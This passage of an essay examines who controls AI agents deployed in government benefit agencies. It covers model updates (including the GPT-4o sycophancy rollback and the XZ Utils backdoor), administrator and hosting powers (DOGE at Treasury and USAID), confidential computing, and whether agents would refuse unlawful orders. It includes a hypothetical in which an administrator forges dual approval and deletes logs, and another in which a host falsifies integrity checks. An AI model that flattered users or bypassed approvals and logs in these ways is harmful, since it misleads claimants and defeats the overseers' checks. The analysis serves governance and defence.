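| Review | The developer, when revising the change | One or two colleagues | Usually nothing |
| Testing | Whoever assembles the final version | Whoever weighs the test results | Any results the supplier publishes |
| Signing | Anyone who can use the signing key | The people who control the key | Whether the signature is valid |
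| Release | The engineers who run the rollout | The same engineers and their managers | A version number and perhaps some notes |
| Acceptance | The agency's administrators | The same administrators, unless updates install automatically | The results of its own tests |

The supplier signs the update file with a private digital key, and the agency's computers check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key approved this exact file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is harmless. An agency that rents its model over a network doesn't receive a file to check.

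If updates install automatically, nobody at the agency can refuse one beforehand. If an administrator has to accept each update, she can refuse one, but she may have little to judge it by except the supplier's notes and her own tests.

Reversing an update, like reversing an edited instruction, does not undo past refusals. It is possible only if the supplier still has the old version.

### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

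In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days, although it had done well in testing. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being too agreeable.

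The automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched it.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system instructions, the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

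OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A benefit agency that used this version would have had the same law, instructions and records on Friday as on Wednesday, but a model more inclined to agree with whoever had written to it. That might have helped the warehouse worker or her former employer, depending on whose letter was more insistent, but this is a guess because OpenAI was describing conversations, not decisions on claims.

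OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behavioural problems block a launch, including problems it cannot measure precisely. Expert testers should therefore have more influence next time, although the company still makes the decision. OpenAI also had no reason to ignore the problem once users had noticed it, whereas a supplier or minister who wanted the new behaviour would not have reversed it.

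### One faulty file and one trusted maintainer

Ordinary software can spread even faster. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. The file needed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check was also faulty and had passed the file. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

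Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind so that others would find the faults first. This did not protect them, because the setting covered only the program, not the small data files that CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers some control over when they received them.

CrowdStrike's failure was an accident that everyone noticed immediately. Earlier that year, somebody had tried to gain secret access through updates to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had long maintained it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the tool for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on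 affected machines. The signatures on these versions were valid because Jia Tan was by then a legitimate maintainer.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux and other fast-updating editions, not the stable versions that most servers run. If it had spread further, one person using a false name could have gained access to a huge number of computers, including those of agencies that had never heard of XZ Utils. AI agents run on the same kinds of shared software, so an agency could vet its model thoroughly and still be exposed to a backdoor like this one.

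### Keeping the old version or taking the new one

An agency can avoid unexpected changes in its model's behavior by pinning the model, which means continuing to use one fixed version. Suppliers often put a date in a version's name for this purpose. Pinning gives the agency time to learn how the model behaves. It also lets a court examining how the agency decided a claim in March have the same model tested in June.

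A model pinned to one version keeps its known flaws. If a newer version is better at ignoring instructions hidden in a claimant's letter, an agency that stays with the old one chooses to remain more vulnerable to them. Pinning the model also doesn't stop the systems around it from changing, as CrowdStrike's cautious customers discovered with their own software. In its June 2026 draft contract terms for AI, the US government wanted contractors to report certain changes to hosting environments, providers and security controls as well as to models, according to OrangeSlices AI's *GSA Proposes New AI Rules for Government Contractors*.

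An agency also loses a rented version when the supplier retires it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a recent example. On 30 September Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to test models, to shut down the same day. An agency that depended on both would have had to find a new way to test models just when it needed to test a replacement. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't face such a deadline, but it has to find and fix the model's flaws itself.

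Accepting every new version avoids an abrupt replacement but allows the agency's decisions to drift. Suppose an update changes the result in 1% of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims, so that 50 people who would have been refused are paid and 50 who would have been paid are refused. Fifty people a month lose their benefit although the legislature has not changed the law and no official has changed a policy. Because the approval rate stays the same, the agency will find these changes only if it runs the same claims through both versions and compares the results one by one.

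Officials can also misuse that comparison. Suppose three available versions would refuse 28%, 30% and 33% of last month's claims. A minister who wants more refusals can choose the third and justify it by its speed or price. She would not need anyone at the supplier to tamper with the model, or anyone to change its instructions. The agency should therefore record which version it uses, which others it tested, and why it chose that one.

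### What suppliers must tell the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts through which other US federal agencies buy goods and services. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's new AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The clause covers agentic systems and takes precedence over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

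Before a contractor replaces or discontinues a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side. This period should last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is long enough for the benefit agency to rerun a month of old claims, if it has already written its tests. But many contractors resell another company's model. As Zava points out, when that company retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the government within five business days and do its best to provide the successor once it is available.

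The rule on harmful changes gives limited protection. A contractor must tell the government about a material change that increases bias, loosens safeguards or makes answers less accurate, but only within seven days of identifying it. The altered threshold in the benefit agency's instructions led the agency to refuse the benefit to 450 people a month, or about 15 a day. If an update had the same effect and the contractor took 30 days to notice it and another seven to report it, the agency would have refused about 555 people before it learned of the change. A smaller bias against one town might not count as material, and a contractor that had introduced it on purpose would be unlikely to report it.

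The government can look for such changes because the clause lets it run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. Contractors lobbied hard over the wording, and some duties became weaker. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, said contractors "must provide" the tools for these tests, while the final clause calls for best efforts. But the government may now suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers may find that right hard to use, since nobody would be left to decide the claims.

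Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that in June GSA asked for comments on whether its draft clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where an alteration "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". Under the same draft, contractors did not have to disclose their model weights. GSA's question was about foreign control, but an American supplier could make the same alteration.

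All these notices go to the government. They can protect an agency from its supplier, but they do little for claimants if the agency's own leaders asked for the change, because the clause does not require anyone to tell claimants or the courts that hear their appeals.

### How a circular reaches officials

GSA sent the AI clause to its staff in a memo, a much older method. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers use new rules at once and requires them to do so from a set date. It also lets them decide whether to add the rules to contracts already awarded. For a while, then, two similar contracts may have different terms because two officers made different choices.

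A new circular at the benefit agency would also spread unevenly. One caseworker might apply it on Monday, another might finish her old files first, and a third might phone the legal office because a paragraph seems to contradict the law. If the circular contains a mistake, somebody may find it before it has affected everyone, whereas a model update can apply to every claim from the first night.

Caseworkers apply a new circular at different times, which is unfair to claimants. A claimant should not lose her benefit because her file went to a caseworker who reads circulars promptly. But many people read each circular, and some question the change while there is still time to correct it.

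An agency can get some of that time by releasing software in stages. It might run a new model on copies of real claims alongside the old one for two weeks, then use it for 1% of claims and gradually increase the share. Staged releases catch honest mistakes well, as long as someone tests for the right thing. They protect much less against a minister who wants more refusals, because a successful trial would only show her that the update works. To get the benefit of the circular, the agency would also have to show the results to people who could object, such as its remaining caseworkers or the tribunal that hears appeals.

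Even officials who receive a memo may now interpret it less independently. Koses asks GSA's staff to take their questions about the new rules to GSAi, the agency's AI chatbot, before they email the policy division. This probably saves time. But if most staff get their interpretation from the same chatbot, they are more likely to share its mistakes, and the policy division will receive fewer emails from confused staff that might have alerted it to a badly written rule.

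## Administrator accounts and hosting

Every check on an update depends on settings that somebody can change. An agency may require two people to approve a new model version, but an administrator sets in the software whose approval counts. Administrator accounts therefore give access to nearly all the other control points, as do the servers the agents run on.

### What a top-level account can do

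Most organisations keep their accounts in one central system, which checks who is logging in and what that person may do. In Microsoft's version, Entra, the most powerful role is Global Administrator. According to Microsoft, people with this role can read and change almost every administrative setting in their organisation, and can raise their own access to read data. Other systems have equivalents, such as the "root" account on a Linux server.

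Suppose an administrator at the warehouse worker's agency wants to change "half" to "three quarters" in the agents' instructions. The agency requires two members of the policy unit to approve each edit, and she isn't one of them. She creates a second account and adds both it and her own to the list of approvers. She makes the edit with one account and approves it with both, then removes them from the list and deletes the log entries, so the approval rule appears unchanged. This might take her half an hour. From the next morning, the agents refuse about 15 more people a day.

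The same account could let her alter claimants' records or connect the agents to a different model. If a colleague noticed, she could disable his account before he reversed the edit. Even cancelling her account might not end her control. The Prowler security tool's documentation page *Global Administrator role has fewer than 5 members* warns that someone who steals such an account can switch off security controls and create a lasting way back in.

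The administrator's power has limits. She cannot erase what has already left the system. If software immediately copies each log entry to an archive run by an outside auditor, deleting the original leaves the copy intact and makes the auditor suspicious. If the agency rents its model, she can replace it but cannot alter its weights. She may also know very little about benefit law, in which case she needs someone else to tell her which phrase to change.

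### How many administrators an organisation should have

Microsoft advises giving the Global Administrator role to fewer than five people. Two widely used security checklists, both available from the security company Tenable, also set a minimum. Tenable's *5.26 Ensure fewer than 5 users have global administrator assignment* specifies two to four. According to Tenable's *MS.AAD.7.1v1*, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, allows two to eight because some organisations need extra accounts for emergencies. With at least two administrators, an organisation can carry on when one is ill or locked out. The maximum is mainly there to limit the number of accounts that could be stolen.

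An agency that follows this advice may still have more than four holders. Microsoft recommends two emergency accounts, not assigned to any individual, for use when all the normal administrators are locked out, and anyone who can get those credentials is a holder. An agency can also assign the role to a group, and the group's owner then decides who becomes an administrator. People in some lesser roles can change other people's credentials, which can let them gain the top role, so Microsoft recommends fewer than ten privileged role assignments in total. People who move to another team often keep their old access until somebody reviews it.

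Keeping the number of administrators small helps guard against ministers as well as thieves. If each administrator can act alone, a minister needs only one who is willing, and she has fewer people to ask among four than among 40. But she can also replace four people in an afternoon, and only four people are well placed to notice an abuse and tell a journalist. Microsoft's software can require someone else's approval before an administrator's rights become active. The minister would then need two willing people, provided that no administrator can switch off the requirement alone.

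### One day of write access at the US Treasury

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, pays most of the federal government's bills. *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, reports that the bureau made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025. Most agencies submit their payments through the bureau's Secure Payment System. One official enters a list of payments, and another has to certify it.

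In January 2025 the Treasury appointed two DOGE employees to projects involving these systems. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, calls them employee A and employee B. The bureau gave employee B an account to view, copy and print data in three payment systems. On 31 January an administrator also gave B the power to change data in the Secure Payment System, including payment amounts.

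B received read/write access by mistake. The person requesting the access had amended the request several times, and the last entry was "read/write". Nobody at the bureau was responsible for checking the access granted against the access approved. Staff corrected the error within a day. Both audits found that B had made no changes, and officials believed that B never knew about the extra access.

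Treasury OIG specifies that B could write to the system's database. Someone with that access may be able to bypass the screens where one official enters a payment and another certifies it. It is uncertain whether B could have changed a payment unnoticed, since later checks might have caught it. But requiring two officials to act protects payments only if the people who maintain the database can't get around the requirement.

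Employee A had no account, which made A's activity harder to trace. A could ask the bureau's staff to open any payment system and show the data on their screens. Officials told GAO that they could not list everything A had seen, because this "over the shoulder" access leaves no log entries tied to the person looking. An agency that relied on its logs would have the same trouble with a minister who watched an administrator's screen, because the logs would show only the administrator's name.

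Accounts of DOGE's purpose differ. Officials told GAO that the team wanted to understand how payments flow and to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. Federal judge Theodore Chuang wrote in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk*, a ruling reproduced by FindLaw, that DOGE sought access in order to freeze payments by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. The acting Treasury secretary had warned that there might be no legal authority to stop a payment that an agency had certified.

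The bureau had fully carried out only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked. Employee B received access without signing the security rules or completing the training, and then emailed an unencrypted file with the names and payments of more than 350 people to DOGE staff at another agency. The bureau discovered the email only when it examined B's laptop, after B had resigned on 6 February. Treasury OIG, by contrast, found the bureau's controls generally adequate, but it looked at the payment systems as a whole, while GAO concentrated on how the bureau handled one unusual user. GAO says its findings on who had access are preliminary, and it is still investigating what A saw.

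Neither audit found that DOGE had altered a payment. GAO is more concerned that the same gaps could let other people with broad access, such as system administrators, do serious harm.

### The lockout at USAID

At USAID, people with administrator accounts used their access. DOGE employees arrived at the agency's headquarters around 27 January 2025, and within a week they had "root access", the highest level, to its systems. According to Chuang's ruling, published on FindLaw, they could also use any employee's USAID email account to read, send and delete messages. By 2 February, 2,000 staff email accounts no longer worked.

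The DOGE team also reportedly demanded that only its own members be able to authorise payments. It did so after White House officials learned that another department's system had paid some USAID grantees overseas, which was apparently the normal procedure.

On 1 February USAID's security director, John Vorhees, and his deputy, Brian McGill, tried to keep the DOGE team out of restricted rooms and away from classified material. Elon Musk, who led DOGE in practice, reportedly phoned USAID's leaders and security officers to demand access. The team got in, and Vorhees and McGill were soon on administrative leave. A USAID cybersecurity employee reported that team members without security clearances had used administrator rights to give themselves access to restricted areas. Katie Miller, a DOGE official, said nobody had seen classified material without the proper clearance.

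Closing USAID took decisions by the president and senior officials as well as administrator rights. Donald Trump had ordered a pause in foreign aid and, according to Musk, agreed that the agency should shut. Peter Marocco, who was performing the deputy administrator's duties, told the court that he and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had "ultimate authority" over personnel decisions. By 7 February the government had put 2,140 of the agency's 4,765 directly hired employees on leave, and it would have put about as many again on leave that night if a court had not intervened.

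The accounts did make the shutdown much faster. They also took away the staff's usual ways of slowing it, such as setting a file aside, because those depend on having access. DOGE had done something similar on 20 January at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, where it locked senior career officials out of systems containing data on federal workers.

In March 2025 Chuang ruled that DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by shutting down USAID, and ordered the government to restore staff access to its systems. An appeals court suspended his order ten days later, and the case was still open in February 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*. Chuang wrote his account of events before the two sides had exchanged all their evidence, and parts of it rest on press reports and anonymous employees.

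Root access at USAID let its holder stop work but not make aid workers run a different programme, because removing a worker's account only stops that person from working. If AI agents did the work, the same access would let its holder change what the agency did while keeping it running, and claimants would still receive letters that looked normal. No government has yet run an agency in which anyone could test this.

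### What the operator of the servers can do

An agency's administrators often work on computers that belong to someone else. A hosting company runs the physical machines and the software that divides each one into virtual machines for different customers. The company can pause, copy or delete a virtual machine without logging in to it, so the agency's rules about passwords and approvals do not prevent this.

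The easiest thing a host can do is stop the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. A host can also copy everything on a machine's disks. For a benefit agency, that would include the claims, the instructions and the logs, as well as the model's weights if the agency runs a downloaded model.

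Replacing the model is harder, but would be more useful to someone who wanted to steer the agency. A host could load an altered model overnight and restart the machine. The agency might check the model's digital fingerprint in the morning, but the checking program also runs on the host's computers, so the host could alter it to report the expected result.

Large cloud companies restrict and log what their own employees can do, so the number of people who could use the host's powers is much smaller than the company's workforce. Outsiders rarely know that number. A government could depend less on a private company by building its own data centre, as the UAE plans to do for most of its agentic systems. The government's own technicians would then have the host's powers, and a minister may find them easier to command than a company with other customers and its own lawyers.

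The company that runs the servers may not be the one that makes the model. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that US agencies use Anthropic's Claude both directly and through products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the government gave agencies six months to stop using the company's products, though it later softened the ban. Goodwin and Salem conclude that one private company can now destabilise critical government functions.

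Goodwin and Salem are right about the dependence on suppliers. The dispute also shows that a supplier able to withdraw its model can block a use it considers wrong, as reluctant officials might once have done. But citizens did not choose Anthropic for that role, and another supplier might have agreed to the use. Goodwin and Salem would prefer Congress to set the limits, and they want career civil servants to warn it when new problems appear.

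### What encryption and protected hardware prevent

If the agency encrypts its stored files and keeps the key to itself, a host that copies the disks can't read them. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt a claim before it can work on it. While the agent is reading the warehouse worker's file, both the readable file and the key are in the machine's memory.

Protected hardware, which the industry calls confidential computing, closes most of this gap. It works roughly like this:

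1. The processor encrypts the part of memory that the agent uses, with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. When the software starts, the chip takes a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with another key, which the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The agency compares the signed fingerprint with the version it approved.
4. If they match, the agency sends the keys that unlock the claims and the model.

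If the host has replaced the software, the fingerprint is different and the agency withholds the keys. The agency has to compare the fingerprints on a computer that the host does not control.

| What the host might try | With encrypted storage only | With protected hardware as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch the service off | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Copy the stored files | Gets unreadable files, if only the agency has the key | Gets unreadable files |
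| Read a claim while the agent works on it | Succeeds | Fails, unless someone breaks the hardware |
| Replace the model or the software | May succeed | Fails if the fingerprint covers what was replaced and the agency checks it |

Someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat its hardware protections. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between the memory and the processor and extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use those keys to forge the signed fingerprint. The attack requires physical access, which data centre staff have.

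Protected hardware also doesn't defend against the agency's own leaders. The chip confirms that the machine is running approved software, but an administrator inside the agency decides which software fingerprints to accept. If she approves a version that contains "three quarters", the hardware will protect that version from interference just as it protected the old one.

### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving backup batteries out of a server room. The centre belonged to the National Information Resources Service, which hosts systems for much of the national government. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and staff shut down the rest to protect them. The government first counted 647 systems out of service, then later raised the figure to 709, partly because the centre's own list of the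 systems it hosted had also been inaccessible.

For days after the fire, people could not use the government's main online services portal, their digital identity cards or the post office's bank. Two weeks later, only about a third of the systems were working again. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working files. It held about 858 terabytes, and there was no copy elsewhere.

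The fire was an accident and did not involve AI agents, but it shows how much of a government can depend on one building and the few people who work there. A host who wanted to stop those services could have done so more quickly and selectively, for example by switching off only one ministry's systems.

South Korea's officials handled some services on paper while the systems were down. A benefit agency that had replaced its caseworkers with agents would have nobody to do that. It could protect itself against a fire by keeping a working copy of the agents and their data with a second host, but this would give a second set of technicians access to everything, and the agency would have to guard against them too.

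### Albania's AI minister and the agency behind it

In Albania, one agency holds most of these control points. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs the government's network and data centre, provides electronic signatures, and manages e-Albania, the website where people get public services and official documents. AKSHI answers to the prime minister, according to Tirana Times. It also built Diella, which began as a chatbot on e-Albania in January 2025 and received the title of minister later that year.

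Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a way to fight corruption in public contracts. In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, and accused two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, of leading the group.

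The allegations concern contracts, and prosecutors have not accused anyone of tampering with Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that Diella's development was not among the affected tenders. SPAK has examined 19 procurements with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors say the group chose the winners in advance, inflated prices, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints.

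None of this has been proved in court. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. At that point nobody had been indicted. The Supreme Court has since released Karçanaj from house arrest. She must report to the authorities twice a month and may not leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK*. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that she spent more than three hours at the prosecutors' office on 12 October and that the investigation was continuing.

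It is much less clear what Diella decides. Rama has said it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids, but according to IntelliNews, the government had still not fully explained how in August. In an undated statement, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of autumn of the following year for bringing AI into procurement. In October 2026, a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her as saying that the use of AI in procurement would start that autumn.

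On 17 November, Diella presented a new centralised procurement system in a video message. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) describes the system as a reform meant to increase transparency and reduce paperwork. Rama said that everything would pass through Diella, according to the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama*, and he announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni. "Everything" could mean that Diella will score the bids, or only that officials and companies will use it to fill in forms. No government announcement establishes that Diella currently chooses the winner of a tender.

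If it ever does, the same small group of administrators at AKSHI could control the instructions for scoring bids, the records of past contracts, the servers and the signatures on the final award. These administrators can be bribed even though Diella cannot, and there would be fewer of them to pay than there are officials on tender committees across the government.

Prosecutors also allege that the group threatened competitors to make them drop their complaints. If so, the group must have feared that a complaint could still upset a rigged tender, which gives some reason for hope. A losing bidder would have the same right to complain about Diella's choice, as long as the people who decide the complaint do not rely on AKSHI for their evidence.

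## Whether AI agents would refuse unlawful orders as officials sometimes do

An administrator who controls every account at a benefit agency still needs its AI agents to follow her orders. In 1920, most officials in Berlin refused to work for Wolfgang Kapp even though he had soldiers in the government quarter. Today's AI models also refuse some requests. Whether they would refuse a minister's order to deny benefits to a disloyal town depends on how their developers trained them and on whether they can recognise the order as unlawful.

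### Obedience by default

In *AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI in the US executive branch to offer little resistance to unlawful orders. Human subordinates may refuse such orders because the law protects them from losing their jobs for it, a later president might prosecute them if they comply, or the order conflicts with their moral or political commitments. An AI system has none of these incentives by default, so the scholars assume that developers will optimise it to obey the president unless the law requires otherwise.

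They make a similar prediction about disclosure. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government disclosed them. Government AI "will not whistleblow" by default, they argue, because its builders will have to design it to keep secrets. Officials may then give it their most controversial work.

According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), it is unclear whether the threat of sanctions would deter AI agents, since their motivations may differ greatly from those of people. Victims could also lose a remedy. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal law that allows suits against a "person".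 If an AI agent in the warden's job did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the state is immune and the agent deceived the medical staff.

Forethought is less sure that obedience will be the default. It expects public pressure to make government AI follow the law and ethical norms, but fears that a determined leader could overcome it. In one of its scenarios, a popular president demands systems that put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks, and deploys them despite resignations and protests in the press. Both forecasts depend on what governments ask for and what suppliers agree to sell.

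### An agent that follows the law

O'Keefe proposed an alternative in 2022, in a series of posts beginning with *Law-Following AI 1*. A law-following AI obeys the law as if it were a person subject to it, whether or not its user wants it to. In the 2025 version, the agent is loyal to the people it works for, but it refuses illegal orders and will not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to pass a test of this behaviour before a government may use them in roles where lawlessness would be especially dangerous, such as policing or running prisons.

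Under older proposals, programmers would translate statutes into code, as the designers of the Dutch student grants system did. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because models can read statutes and court rulings directly. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than 40 scholars. Newer models have since overtaken o3.

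A model that can pass a law exam will not necessarily obey the law, so developers have to train the behaviour separately. The 2025 article does not prescribe a method, but a developer could adapt the ones it already uses to teach other refusals:

1. Lawyers write out the legal principles and a large set of example orders, some lawful and some not.
2. The model responds to each order.
3. The lawyers, or a second model that has the written principles, grade the responses.
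4. Training adjusts the weights to make responses like the highly graded ones more likely.
5. The developer tests the model on orders it has not seen.

The examples of lawful orders matter as much as the examples of unlawful ones, because without them the model might learn to refuse anything controversial. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that no existing training method guarantees that a model will learn to tell the two apart.

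They would also have the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a precedent. Some scholars at the workshop worried that imposing duties on agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

### Whose reading of the law

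An order to refuse benefits to everyone in a disloyal town is easy to recognize as unlawful, but few orders will be so blatant. Suppose a statute grants benefits to people who leave a job after a "substantial" cut in their hours, and the agents' instructions define "substantial" as half. If the minister has someone change that to three quarters, a law-following agent has to work out whether the new threshold is legal.

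The agent could rely on its own reading of "substantial". O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that it might then reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could destabilise the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. If tribunals have repeatedly awarded payments to people whose hours fell by 60%, the agent should object to the new threshold. The agent must leave anything improper out of its prediction, such as the chance that a judge would take a bribe.

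Predicting how courts would rule works poorly for questions that no court is likely to hear, and many legal limits on the executive branch raise such questions. The US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If AI agents have to accept these interpretations, a president can get an unlawful order past them by having his own lawyers approve it. If the agents may reject them, software can overrule an official who has legal authority to interpret the law. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject them.

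Judges could also gain too much influence. If every agent immediately followed the latest ruling, one district judge's mistake would change decisions across the whole government. The 2025 article suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

The developers would still have to choose how their models interpret statutes. Some human judges keep close to a statute's words and others give more weight to its purpose, so claimants and officials encounter both approaches. If one model interprets the statute, its developer's choice applies to every claim.

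For unsettled questions, O'Keefe and his co-authors quote a suggestion from the forecast *AI 2027* that military AI systems could stay out of an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. A benefit agency's agents could likewise pass disputed claims to caseworkers. If the agency has no caseworkers left, the claims go unpaid, and a minister who wanted to deny them would succeed without having to win the legal argument.

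### What the developers' own rules require

No law yet requires any of this, so when a government buys a commercial model, the developer has decided what it will refuse to do. Several developers publish their rules for these refusals.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. The document directs Claude to refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* singles out this passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

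The same document generally ranks human oversight of AI above Claude's ethical judgment. Claude can still refuse orders because Anthropic defines oversight narrowly. It may act as a "conscientious objector" and decline to take part in something abhorrent, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist when authorized people stop or retrain it. A minister whose agents refuse an order can therefore switch them off and look for another model that will carry it out.

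If Claude finds evidence that the business it is working for is running a fraud that will harm thousands of people, Askell and Carlsmith prefer that it raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. Claude may lack context, somebody may have planted the evidence, and it could repeat the same error across many conversations. Anthropic's rules therefore largely match the prediction of O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter on disclosure, but not on obedience, because Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some orders from the people in charge.

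OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, and the company calls one of them, "faithfulness to human intent", the foundation of its approach. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The minister's wishes would therefore count unless they crossed one of OpenAI's boundaries. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A careful minister would avoid naming the town, which would make her order a difficult case.

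Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Both Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules require that people be able to stop the model. The rules could conflict when a minister who lawfully holds office gives an illegitimate order. Anthropic's rules give the model a reason to refuse. The principle of putting human control first could mean obeying the minister, because she is the human in charge, or refusing her if the agency's rules forbid the order. That principle alone does not settle who is in control when a minister and a court disagree.

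These documents describe what the companies want, and their models may behave differently. Anthropic warned in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Anthropic's constitution also does not fully cover its specialised models, and a government may well be using one, such as Claude Gov.

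### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

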